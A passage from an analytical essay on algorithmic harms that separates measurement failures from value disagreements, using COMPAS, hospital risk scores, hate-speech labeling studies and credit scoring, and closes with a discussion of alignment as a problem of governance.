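For a random pair of defendants, the 1-to-10 COMPAS score correctly ranked who was at greater risk about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some of the errors may come from inaccurate information that better measurement could fix, such as mistakes in a criminal record or untruthful answers on the questionnaire. The rest come from later events that no questionnaire can record in advance, such as losing a job or falling out with a neighbor.

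An invented example shows that uncertainty about the future is enough to produce the conflict. Suppose every defendant has either a 70 percent or a 30 percent chance of reoffending, and a score identifies each person's chance exactly. It labels those with a 70 percent chance high risk. The groups differ only in how many such people they contain:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 70 percent chance | 500 | 250 |
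| People with a 30 percent chance | 500 | 750 |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| PPV | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 56% |

This score measures the present without error, yet its false positive rate is more than twice as high for group A as for group B, a pattern similar to the one ProPublica found. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same assumption in their theorem, which holds even if the score's designers know the exact probability for people with any given set of characteristics.

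A tester can find out how much of a real score's error comes from poor measurement by improving the information about defendants and checking whether the predictions get better. When they stop improving, the remaining error is uncertainty, at least until someone is able to measure another useful fact.

### Arrests in place of crimes

COMPAS does have a measurement failure in its outcome data. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only arrests. Chouldechova cites 2015 FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so many people in the data may have reoffended without being arrested. If police catch offenders of one race more often, both sides of the dispute were using distorted figures.

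In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) asked how much this could matter. They supposed that white defendants had really reoffended as often as Black defendants but that police had missed the difference, about 12 percent of all white defendants. The result depends on what scores these hidden reoffenders had. ProPublica's counts give two possibilities, in which they scored like the white defendants with no new arrest or like those with one:

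| | Black defendants, recorded | White defendants, recorded | White, hidden reoffenders scored like those not arrested | White, hidden reoffenders scored like those arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% | 51% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 23% | 16% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 54% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 67% | 77% |

In both cases one of the gaps in error rates grows and neither shrinks. Under other assumptions about the hidden reoffenders, one gap can shrink, but Fogliato and colleagues show that they cannot both shrink. In the last column COMPAS would also fail Northpointe's standard, because 77 percent of white defendants labeled higher-risk would have reoffended, compared with 63 percent of Black defendants with the same label. With equal base rates, a better score could mathematically meet both standards, so the case would look much more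 like a measurement failure. The calculation assumes for simplicity that police caught every Black reoffender and made no false arrests.

Nobody knows whether the true rates are equal, and the bias in arrests can run in either direction. For drug crimes, Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, though Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of cases with a white offender and 42 percent of those with a Black offender. The figures were 36 and 19 percent for robbery, and 73 and 67 percent for murder.

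Much of this difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where 89 percent of the recorded offenders in simple assaults were Black, police made arrests in 26 percent of simple assaults. In and around Nashville, where 57 percent were Black, police made arrests in 54 percent. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The data leave out unreported crimes and may not represent other states, but they make it hard to say which way arrests distort a score that covers many kinds of crime.

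Jacobs and Wallach write with more certainty that using arrests as a proxy encodes racist policing and so leads to the disparities ProPublica found. Arrests may have contributed, but the score with exact risks produced similar disparities without any measurement error. Correcting the arrest records could widen the gap, narrow it or reverse part of it. Unless the corrected base rates were equal, ProPublica and Northpointe would still disagree.

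### The case against separating values from measurement

Dividing COMPAS into a value disagreement and a measurement failure assumes that the two are different things. Several philosophers and social scientists have given reasons to doubt this, which combine into one argument:

1. People dispute the meaning of concepts such as risk, merit and fairness, so nobody can decide what to measure without taking a side.
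2. The validity of a measure depends partly on the consequences of using it, and judging consequences requires values.
3. No evidence makes a measure certain, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Choosing how to measure people is a way of governing them.
5. Every choice about measurement is therefore also a choice about values, and nobody can attribute a harm to one rather than the other.

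The first premise comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who introduced the idea of an essentially contested concept in the 1950s. Rodriguez Duque, Tal and Barbic (2023) apply a similar idea to questionnaires in *The role of ethical and social values in psychosocial measurement*. A broken finger may matter much more to a violinist's well-being than to a philosopher's. Anyone designing a questionnaire about physical functioning has to decide how much fingers count, and that decision depends on what people value. The researchers contrast physical functioning with temperature, whose definition does not depend on ethical values in the same way.

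COMPAS produces separate scores for the risk of any new offense, of violence and of failure to appear in court, and a judge has to decide which of these risks justifies keeping someone in jail. The choice matters, because only 20 percent of the people with a higher-risk score for violence had a new arrest for a violent crime. But once a judge has chosen violence, people who would have chosen differently can still check how well the score predicts it. A choice of values therefore has to come before measurement, but it doesn't follow that the measurement itself is a matter of values.

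The second premise is Samuel Messick's idea of consequential validity. Messick argued that how people define a measure changes how they use it, which in turn changes what it measures. Zhao (2023) discusses an example in *Measuring the Nonexistent*. Aspiring doctors took more science courses and fewer humanities courses to raise their scores on the medical school admission test, and this made the test a worse predictor of success in medical school. Zhao concludes that validity should rest on how people use and check a measure, and need not assume that a real quantity existed before anyone measured it.

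This is a problem if measurement failure means a mismatch with a fixed fact in the world, but not if it means falling short of a standard the measure's users already accept. The medical schools wanted students who would succeed, and the test failed by that standard when it got worse at finding them. That consequence is evidence about the measure. Other consequences are bad even when the measure works, as when a judge uses an accurate risk score to keep more people in jail. Messick's premise covers both kinds of consequence, but only the second has to be settled by asking what people value.

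The philosopher Richard Rudner made the case for the third premise in 1953. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis always might be wrong, and needs more evidence before declaring a drug free of poison than before declaring a batch of belt buckles free of defects. The same reasoning applies to a cutoff on a risk score. Let r be a defendant's chance of reoffending, and suppose that missing a reoffender is k times as bad as wrongly labeling someone high risk. The label then does less expected harm than leaving it off when

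r > 1/(1 + k)

Chouldechova cites estimates from 2.6 to more than 15 for k, the number of times worse it is to miss a reoffender than to wrongly label someone high risk. If k is 2.6, the court should label anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 28 percent. If k is 15, the cutoff drops to about 6 percent, and the label could cover nearly everyone the court sees. Someone who thinks a wrongful label is ten times as bad as a missed reoffender would set the cutoff at 91 percent.

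Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that someone still has to judge that the probability has enough support. So even publishing an estimate involves values. But the amount of error doesn't depend on those values, which only determine how much of it people should tolerate. Someone who sets the cutoff at 6 percent and someone who sets it at 91 percent can agree that 37 percent of the Black defendants rated higher-risk in Broward County did not reoffend.

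People may not agree on a single figure for how good the COMPAS score is. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) combines two measures of accuracy and one of fairness into an overall figure for COMPAS, which depends on how much weight each person gives each measure. Combining the measures requires a value judgment, but each measure can be calculated without one once people have defined it.

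*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) addresses the fourth premise, arguing that the assumptions inside a measure are decisions, usually hidden ones, that reflect values. For example, an employer who measures the quality of employees by their past salaries will carry old pay gaps between men and women into new promotion decisions, without anyone voting on that rule or announcing it.

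This is a good reason to ask who chose a measure and whether the people it affects had a say. But Jacobs also explains the harm as a mismatch between employee quality and past salary, meaning that salary is a bad measure of quality. That explanation relies on the distinction that the full argument is supposed to eliminate. A rule can be a decision about how to govern people and also fail to measure what its makers intended.

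### What is left of the objection

The first four steps show that values affect every stage of measurement, but the conclusion in the fifth does not follow, because causes can act together and still be distinguishable. If a gas leak and a spark cause an explosion, nobody can say what percentage of it came from the spark, but an investigator can establish that both were present and that removing either would have prevented it. The tests for finding the cause of a harm work the same way, by changing one thing and holding the rest constant.

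Some errors are also errors whatever one values. For example, Crystal's personality scores changed with a résumé's file format. Calling the format irrelevant is a value judgment too, but hardly anyone disputes it, and the parties need only agree on the values involved for an error to count as a measurement failure.

The tests can also give a mixed result, as they do for COMPAS. Part of the harm is a value disagreement, because the parties would still disagree about who should bear the errors even if they knew everything a court could know. Another part is a measurement failure, because replacing arrests with a better record of crime would change the figures for both sides. A third part, the wrong labels that no available information could prevent, is neither of these, but it is what the value disagreement is about.

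A weaker version of the objection still holds, because a finding of measurement failure always depends on an aim and a tolerance for error that somebody has chosen. Measurement experts cannot reach it alone. The size of the failure also depends on those choices. In the invented hospital example, the same cost score accounted for almost none of the missed patients or all of them, depending on the number of places. When people share no understanding of a concept, as may be true of some disputes over where offensive speech becomes hateful, they cannot ask a separate question about measurement until they agree on what the concept means.

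People also cannot always choose their aims first and work out how to measure them afterward. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, argues that some goals may be much easier to specify or train into an AI system than others. Alignment researchers therefore may not be able to find a method that works for any set of values and leave the choice of values to others, although they often assume they can. The same problem arises with simpler systems. Hospitals may choose patients by need, even if they would prefer to choose by how much patients would benefit, because benefit is so hard to estimate. Courts have records of arrests but no complete record of crimes, and a court that relies on arrest records for long enough may come to treat avoiding arrests as the goal.

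## What the cases share and which remedy fits each cause

This table gives a verdict on each case and how well the evidence supports it.

| Case | Stated goal | Measure used | Most informative test | Verdict | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk score | Give extra care to those who need it most | Predicted medical costs | Replacement | Measurement failure | Firm |
| False headlines | Limit misinformation | Fact-checkers' ratings | Fixed facts | Mostly value disagreement | Fairly firm, for removal only |
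| Hate speech labels | Identify hateful posts | Majority vote of raters | Repetition | Mixed | Weak on how much is error |
| Hate speech on Twitter | Remove posts that break the rules | Automated detection and human review | Unused measure | Mostly enforcement failure | Moderate without internal records |
| Personality scores | Find applicants who suit the job | Traits inferred from résumés and profiles | Repetition | Measurement failure | Very firm |
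| Résumé screening | Interview the people most worth hiring | Whether the firm would hire them | Replacement | Mixed | Moderate |
| Workday | Match applicants to jobs | AI scores of applications | None possible yet | Unknown | Case still in court |
| Credit scores for short histories | Predict who will repay | Past borrowing in credit reports | Replacement | Mostly measurement failure | Firm on the noise, less so on its size |
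| Upstart | Lend accurately and fairly | Predicted default and early repayment | Full knowledge | Mostly value disagreement | Moderate |
| COMPAS | Estimate who will reoffend | New arrests within two years | Full knowledge | Mixed | Firm on the value disagreement, weak on the effect of arrest data |

Only the hospital's score and the personality scores come close to having a single cause. In most of the other cases, a better measure would remove part of the harm, but people would still disagree about the rest. Sometimes people notice the disagreement only after the measure is fixed. For example, while hospitals ranked patients by cost, they had little reason to ask whether the sickest patients should come before those who would benefit most.

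The two firmest verdicts are of measurement failure, partly because measurement failures are easier to prove. If a tool gives the same résumé two different scores, at least one of them is wrong. A researcher can establish a value disagreement only by ruling out every factual belief that could explain why people want different things, and there is usually another one to check. Establishing an enforcement failure requires knowing why a company did nothing, and the company holds the records. A list of proven cases will therefore tend to contain too many measurement failures.

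### Repairing a measure or withdrawing it

The right repair depends on how the measure fails. A biased proxy needs a new target variable, as at the hospital. Random noise needs repeated measurement. If a hiring tool's errors are independent from one run to the next and have a standard deviation of σ, averaging n runs reduces it to σ/√n, so an employer can halve the noise by averaging four scores for each application. This works only for errors that change between runs, and Crystal's do not. Missing outcomes need new data, which someone has to collect by interviewing or lending to people the system would have rejected.

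When no available measure tracks the construct well enough, the remedy is to stop using the tool. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) audited Crystal and Humantic AI and concluded that neither product could count as a valid test. The audit tested assumptions the vendors themselves had made and took no position on whether personality predicts success at work, so a vendor can't dismiss the result as a difference in philosophy.

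Withdrawing a tool helps only if what replaces it is better. An employer probably loses little by dropping an unstable personality score, but one that drops a résumé-screening model may go back to relying on recruiters, who apparently chose worse than either model in *Hiring as Exploration*.

### Making a company enforce its own rules

A company that has an adequate measure and doesn't use it needs more staff, or pressure to hire them. The simulation by Tonneau and colleagues suggests that roughly 1,000 moderators could have prevented much of the engagement with hateful tweets in German on Twitter, while Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. An auditor who checked only the total number of moderators would miss a shortage in one language.

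Penalties work only if the company thinks it is likely enough to have to pay them. Hiring enough moderators to prevent most engagement with hate speech in German tweets would have cost about 40 percent of the maximum fine each year. A company that cared only about money would therefore have hired them only if it thought its chance of getting the maximum fine was at least about 40 percent a year.

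German law already required platforms to remove illegal hate speech, yet Twitter removed hateful tweets in German no more often than in languages not covered by such a law. Tonneau and colleagues suggest this may be because the authorities fined companies for faulty reporting and procedures rather than for leaving hateful posts up. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was also for breaking transparency rules. Such fines are useful because auditors need data, but they don't make it expensive to ignore hate speech.

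### Choosing whose judgment counts

No measure can settle a value disagreement, so somebody has to decide. The people who lose are more likely to accept the decision if a body with the authority to make it does so openly, hears from those it affects and allows appeals. A legislature has the authority to decide how many people to detain wrongly for each crime prevented, but the company that sells the risk score does not. Some disagreements don't need a single answer. Two online forums can ban different things because users can choose between them, whereas defendants can't choose between courts.

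For hate speech classifiers, the choice of remedy is partly a choice of whose labels to use. Chew and colleagues consider a single shared label appropriate when disagreement depends mainly on the item, and recommend methods that account for individual raters when it depends on the raters. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a classifier that accounts for individual raters and also requires its users to choose whose judgments it follows.

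Five people rated each of 107,620 comments for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 raters also answered questions about themselves. A model trained on this data predicts how each rater would rate a new comment. A platform then specifies the makeup of a jury, usually of twelve people, such as six women and six men. It can also vary the jury by topic, for example by adding Black jurors when a comment concerns race. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and returns the median of those averages.

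The predictions missed a rater's actual score by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the raters' group memberships was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from modeling each rater individually.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyze 16 of the answers. The share of non-white members was 2.9 times as high in these juries as among the original raters, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. On average, the juries reversed 13.6 percent of an ordinary classifier's decisions, and they did so more often on comments the raters had disagreed about.

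Some of those reversals may have happened because the new model's predictions were more accurate, not because of who was on the jury. Its error in predicting the original raters' average rating was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. Separating the two effects would have required comparing the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the original raters.

The jurors in this system are predictions, so they don't discuss the comment, and the real people behind them never see it. Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use juries to avoid taking a position and escape blame for the result. They want platforms to publish who is on the jury so that people can object. That would make the choice of jurors visible, but someone would still need the authority to rule on the objections.

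### An experiment in matching remedies to causes

Raters may disagree because a post is ambiguous or because they apply different standards. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether background information helps more with ambiguity and discussion helps more with different standards.

To tell these apart, they asked each rater to mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single one. On a scale from 0 to 1, let rater i's range run from lᵢ to uᵢ. Then

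ambiguity = average of (uᵢ − lᵢ)

disagreement = average over raters i of Σⱼ [(uⱼ − lⱼ) − overlapᵢⱼ]

where overlapᵢⱼ is the share of i's range that j's range also covers, and the sum runs over all the other raters. The width uⱼ − lⱼ is roughly the overlap to expect by chance.

Suppose two raters both mark the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Ambiguity is 0.6 and disagreement is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so they are unsure but agree. If one marks 0.1 to 0.2 and the other 0.8 to 0.9, ambiguity is 0.1 and disagreement is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, so they disagree even though each is confident.

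The experiment used 50 pairs of words, which people rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which they rated for toxicity. For each task, one group of 25 paid raters saw only the items, a second group also saw context, and a third received extra guidelines. Five people in each group judged each item. The context was the comment being replied to or, for word pairs, a sentence using each word. The guidelines came from 40 other people, who discussed the items online in small groups and proposed rules such as "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic."

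| Items | Remedy | Change for word pairs | Change for comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ambiguous tenth | Context | Ambiguity down 21.4% | Ambiguity down 25.7% |
| Most disputed tenth | Guidelines from discussion | Disagreement down 22.2% | Disagreement down 11.2% |

Context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed items, and guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous ones. Guidelines also made the most disputed word pairs more ambiguous, perhaps because they gave raters more to consider. When every item came with context, ambiguity fell, but disagreement rose by 2.06 percent for word pairs and 3.54 percent for comments. Neither rise was statistically significant. Guidelines had no significant effect across all the items.

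Chen and Zhang then used the same ratings to simulate a targeted policy, which gave context to the most ambiguous tenth of the items and guidelines to any others in the most disputed tenth. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell in both tasks, but the drops were too small to rule out chance. This is a weak test of targeting, because the policy left at least four-fifths of the items unchanged.

The larger effects in the table also need some caution. A tenth of 50 is only five items, and the researchers picked those five because they had scored highest the first time. With five raters per item, some of those scores were probably high by luck, and new raters might have given lower ones without any remedy. Nobody rated the unchanged items a second time to check. But new ratings should then have lowered the scores under the mismatched remedy too, and those drops were not significant.

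A guideline can also reduce disagreement without changing anyone's mind. A rater who sees nothing wrong with condescension may still follow the instructions and mark it as toxic. That is a reasonable way to get consistent labels, but it settles a value disagreement only if the people who wrote the guideline had the right to decide, and in this experiment they were a few paid strangers.

### Sending disputed posts to human reviewers

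Platforms can't hold a discussion about every post, so they must choose which ones people should review. Many systems send reviewers the posts a model is least confident about. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested this on 142,658 comments with a cheap commercial model. The model's confidence did not help find the quarter of comments that had divided human raters most, with an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. For example, the model gave one comment a 96 percent chance of being toxic, although only 30 percent of raters had called it toxic.

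Yadav got an AUC of 0.75 by measuring how unsure the model was about six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult. On a set of 435 comments, this method's advantage over the other was much smaller (0.61 versus 0.56).

The model's confidence was still the better guide to which automatic decisions were likely to be costly. An invented example shows why the most disputed comments may not be the costliest to decide automatically. Suppose leaving up a toxic comment costs a platform 40 and removing a harmless one costs 10. If a share p of raters call a comment toxic, leaving it up has an expected cost of 40p and removing it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). When p is 0.5, removal is cheaper, with an expected cost of 5. When p is 0.2, either choice has an expected cost of 8. Raters disagree more about the first comment, but the automatic decision has a higher expected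 cost for the second. Yadav points out that this calculation treats a split over values as a chance of error.

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) examined both the size of a disagreement and the reasons for it. They ran one language model with five sets of instructions that separately emphasized harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each version decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. If the explanations were similar but the decisions differed, the researchers suspected a conflict of values, because the versions seemed to understand the post the same way.

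They compared the results with human raters' disagreement on 1,000 posts. Here "same" means that at least four of the five versions agreed:

| Explanations | Decisions | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |

People disagreed most about the posts that the researchers had suspected involved values, but only slightly more than about the other posts on which the versions' decisions differed. Overall, the method identified the most disputed quarter of posts with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for a simpler method that used only the differences between explanations. The third row fits the theory poorly. Wawer and Chudziak considered posts with similar explanations and the same decision candidates for automation, but people disagreed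 about these much more than about the posts in the last row. That result may not hold up, because there were only 41 such posts.

In their theory section, Wawer and Chudziak call similar explanations with different decisions "the signature of irreducible value pluralism," but they later warn that their method cannot determine why people disagree. Raters may have lacked context or been careless, and a model's explanation may be a rationalization. One post complained that "these people" were "destroying everything we built." The versions that emphasized harm and community norms favored removing it, and those that emphasized free expression and the law favored keeping it. This could be a conflict of values, but the post also doesn't identify "these people," so a reviewer should look for that context before treating the dispute as one about values. In their simulation, Chen and Zhang also dealt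 with ambiguity first.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A company that calls a bad proxy a hard ethical question can hold meetings about fairness while the proxy stays in use. The company gains time and avoids the cost of a repair, and the proxy's errors keep harming people. If the hospital had responded to the complaint by debating who deserves care, its program would have kept passing over sick Black patients whom nearly everyone in the debate wanted to help.

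The opposite mistake, treating a value disagreement as a technical problem, benefits whoever prefers the current rule. A company can ask for another study each time someone objects, and the rule stays in force in the meantime. A technical answer can also make a disputed choice look settled. Jacobs warns that calling a system fair under a narrow definition can make inequity worse, because the label then applies to its unequal outcomes too.

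A platform that doesn't want to pay for enforcement can excuse itself by calling hate speech too hard to detect or by appealing to free expression. Tonneau and colleagues observe that platforms have often cited free expression while replacing human reviewers with automated systems. They argue that this protects neither speech nor users, because automated systems without human review remove more legitimate posts and leave more hate online.

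Critics and regulators can gain from a wrong diagnosis too. Someone who wants a system to pursue a different goal may find it easier to call its measure broken than to win an argument about the goal. A regulator may look tough by fining a platform for failing to catch harmful posts that the platform can't reliably recognize. The platform's easiest response is to remove anything suspicious, which hurts people who wrote harmless posts.

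When the cause is uncertain, trying a better measure first often makes sense because the result also helps identify the cause. If the parties agree that the new measure is better and still object to the decisions, their disagreement is probably about values. The trial needs a deadline, though, or it can become another way to postpone the decision.

### Is alignment a problem of governance?

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, offers a broader theory of why AI systems fail to do what people want. It borrows from economics the relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Here the AI system is the agent, and things can go wrong along three axes:

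- objectives, or how well the system's formal target captures the real goal;
- information, or how well people can see and check what the system does;
- principals, or whose goals count among the people who build, use or are affected by it.

Bad proxies belong on the objectives axis and value disagreements on the principals axis. Enforcement failure is harder to place on a single axis. At Twitter it was partly a problem of information, because outsiders couldn't see how the company spent its moderation budget, but letting them see it would not have made the company spend more.

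LaCroix argues that fixing one axis doesn't fix the others, and that each needs its own institutions. Regulators and liability rules can influence objectives, audits and incident reports can supply information, and public consultation can widen the set of principals. LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance "rather than engineering alone." The theory also predicts that alignment gets harder as systems become more general and affect more people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, was comparatively easy to align because it had a narrow goal and few people had a direct stake in it.

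The hospital's score counts against a strong version of this claim. Changing what the model predicted removed most of the racial gap without a new institution, while having doctors review the old scores barely reduced it. The evidence from consumer credit is mixed. Albanesi and Vamossy's machine learning model narrowed the gaps in accuracy by more than half, but Blattner and Nelson found that among mortgage applicants, thin credit files mattered more than the choice of model.

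LaCroix could reply that poor governance explains why the hospital's repair came so late. The researchers found the fault because they had records that outsiders rarely get, and nothing obliged the manufacturer to act on it. Jacobs would add that the decision to predict cost was itself an act of governance. Both points are fair, but if changing one variable counts as governance, the claim is too broad to help a company decide whether it needs a statistician or a public hearing.

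LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure how misaligned a system is when its goal is sufficiently complex. Anyone with a reliable measure of the gap between the proxy and the goal could use it to build a better proxy, but no reliable measure exists for such goals. In the hospital case, researchers built a better proxy this way, using chronic conditions both to measure the gap and to train a new model. That measure was imperfect, but it exposed the error and let researchers correct most of it. LaCroix's argument may still hold for goals such as fairness, for which people share no standard.

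The governance claim fits Twitter, Upstart and COMPAS much better. Twitter could have found far more of the hate speech that people saw, Upstart's monitor had trained a model with a smaller racial gap, and both sides of the COMPAS dispute accepted the main figures. These cases lacked either a reason for the company to act or a decision about whose aim should prevail. Even at the hospital, governance becomes the main problem once the proxy is fixed, because someone has to decide how many places to pay for and whether to fill them by need or by benefit.
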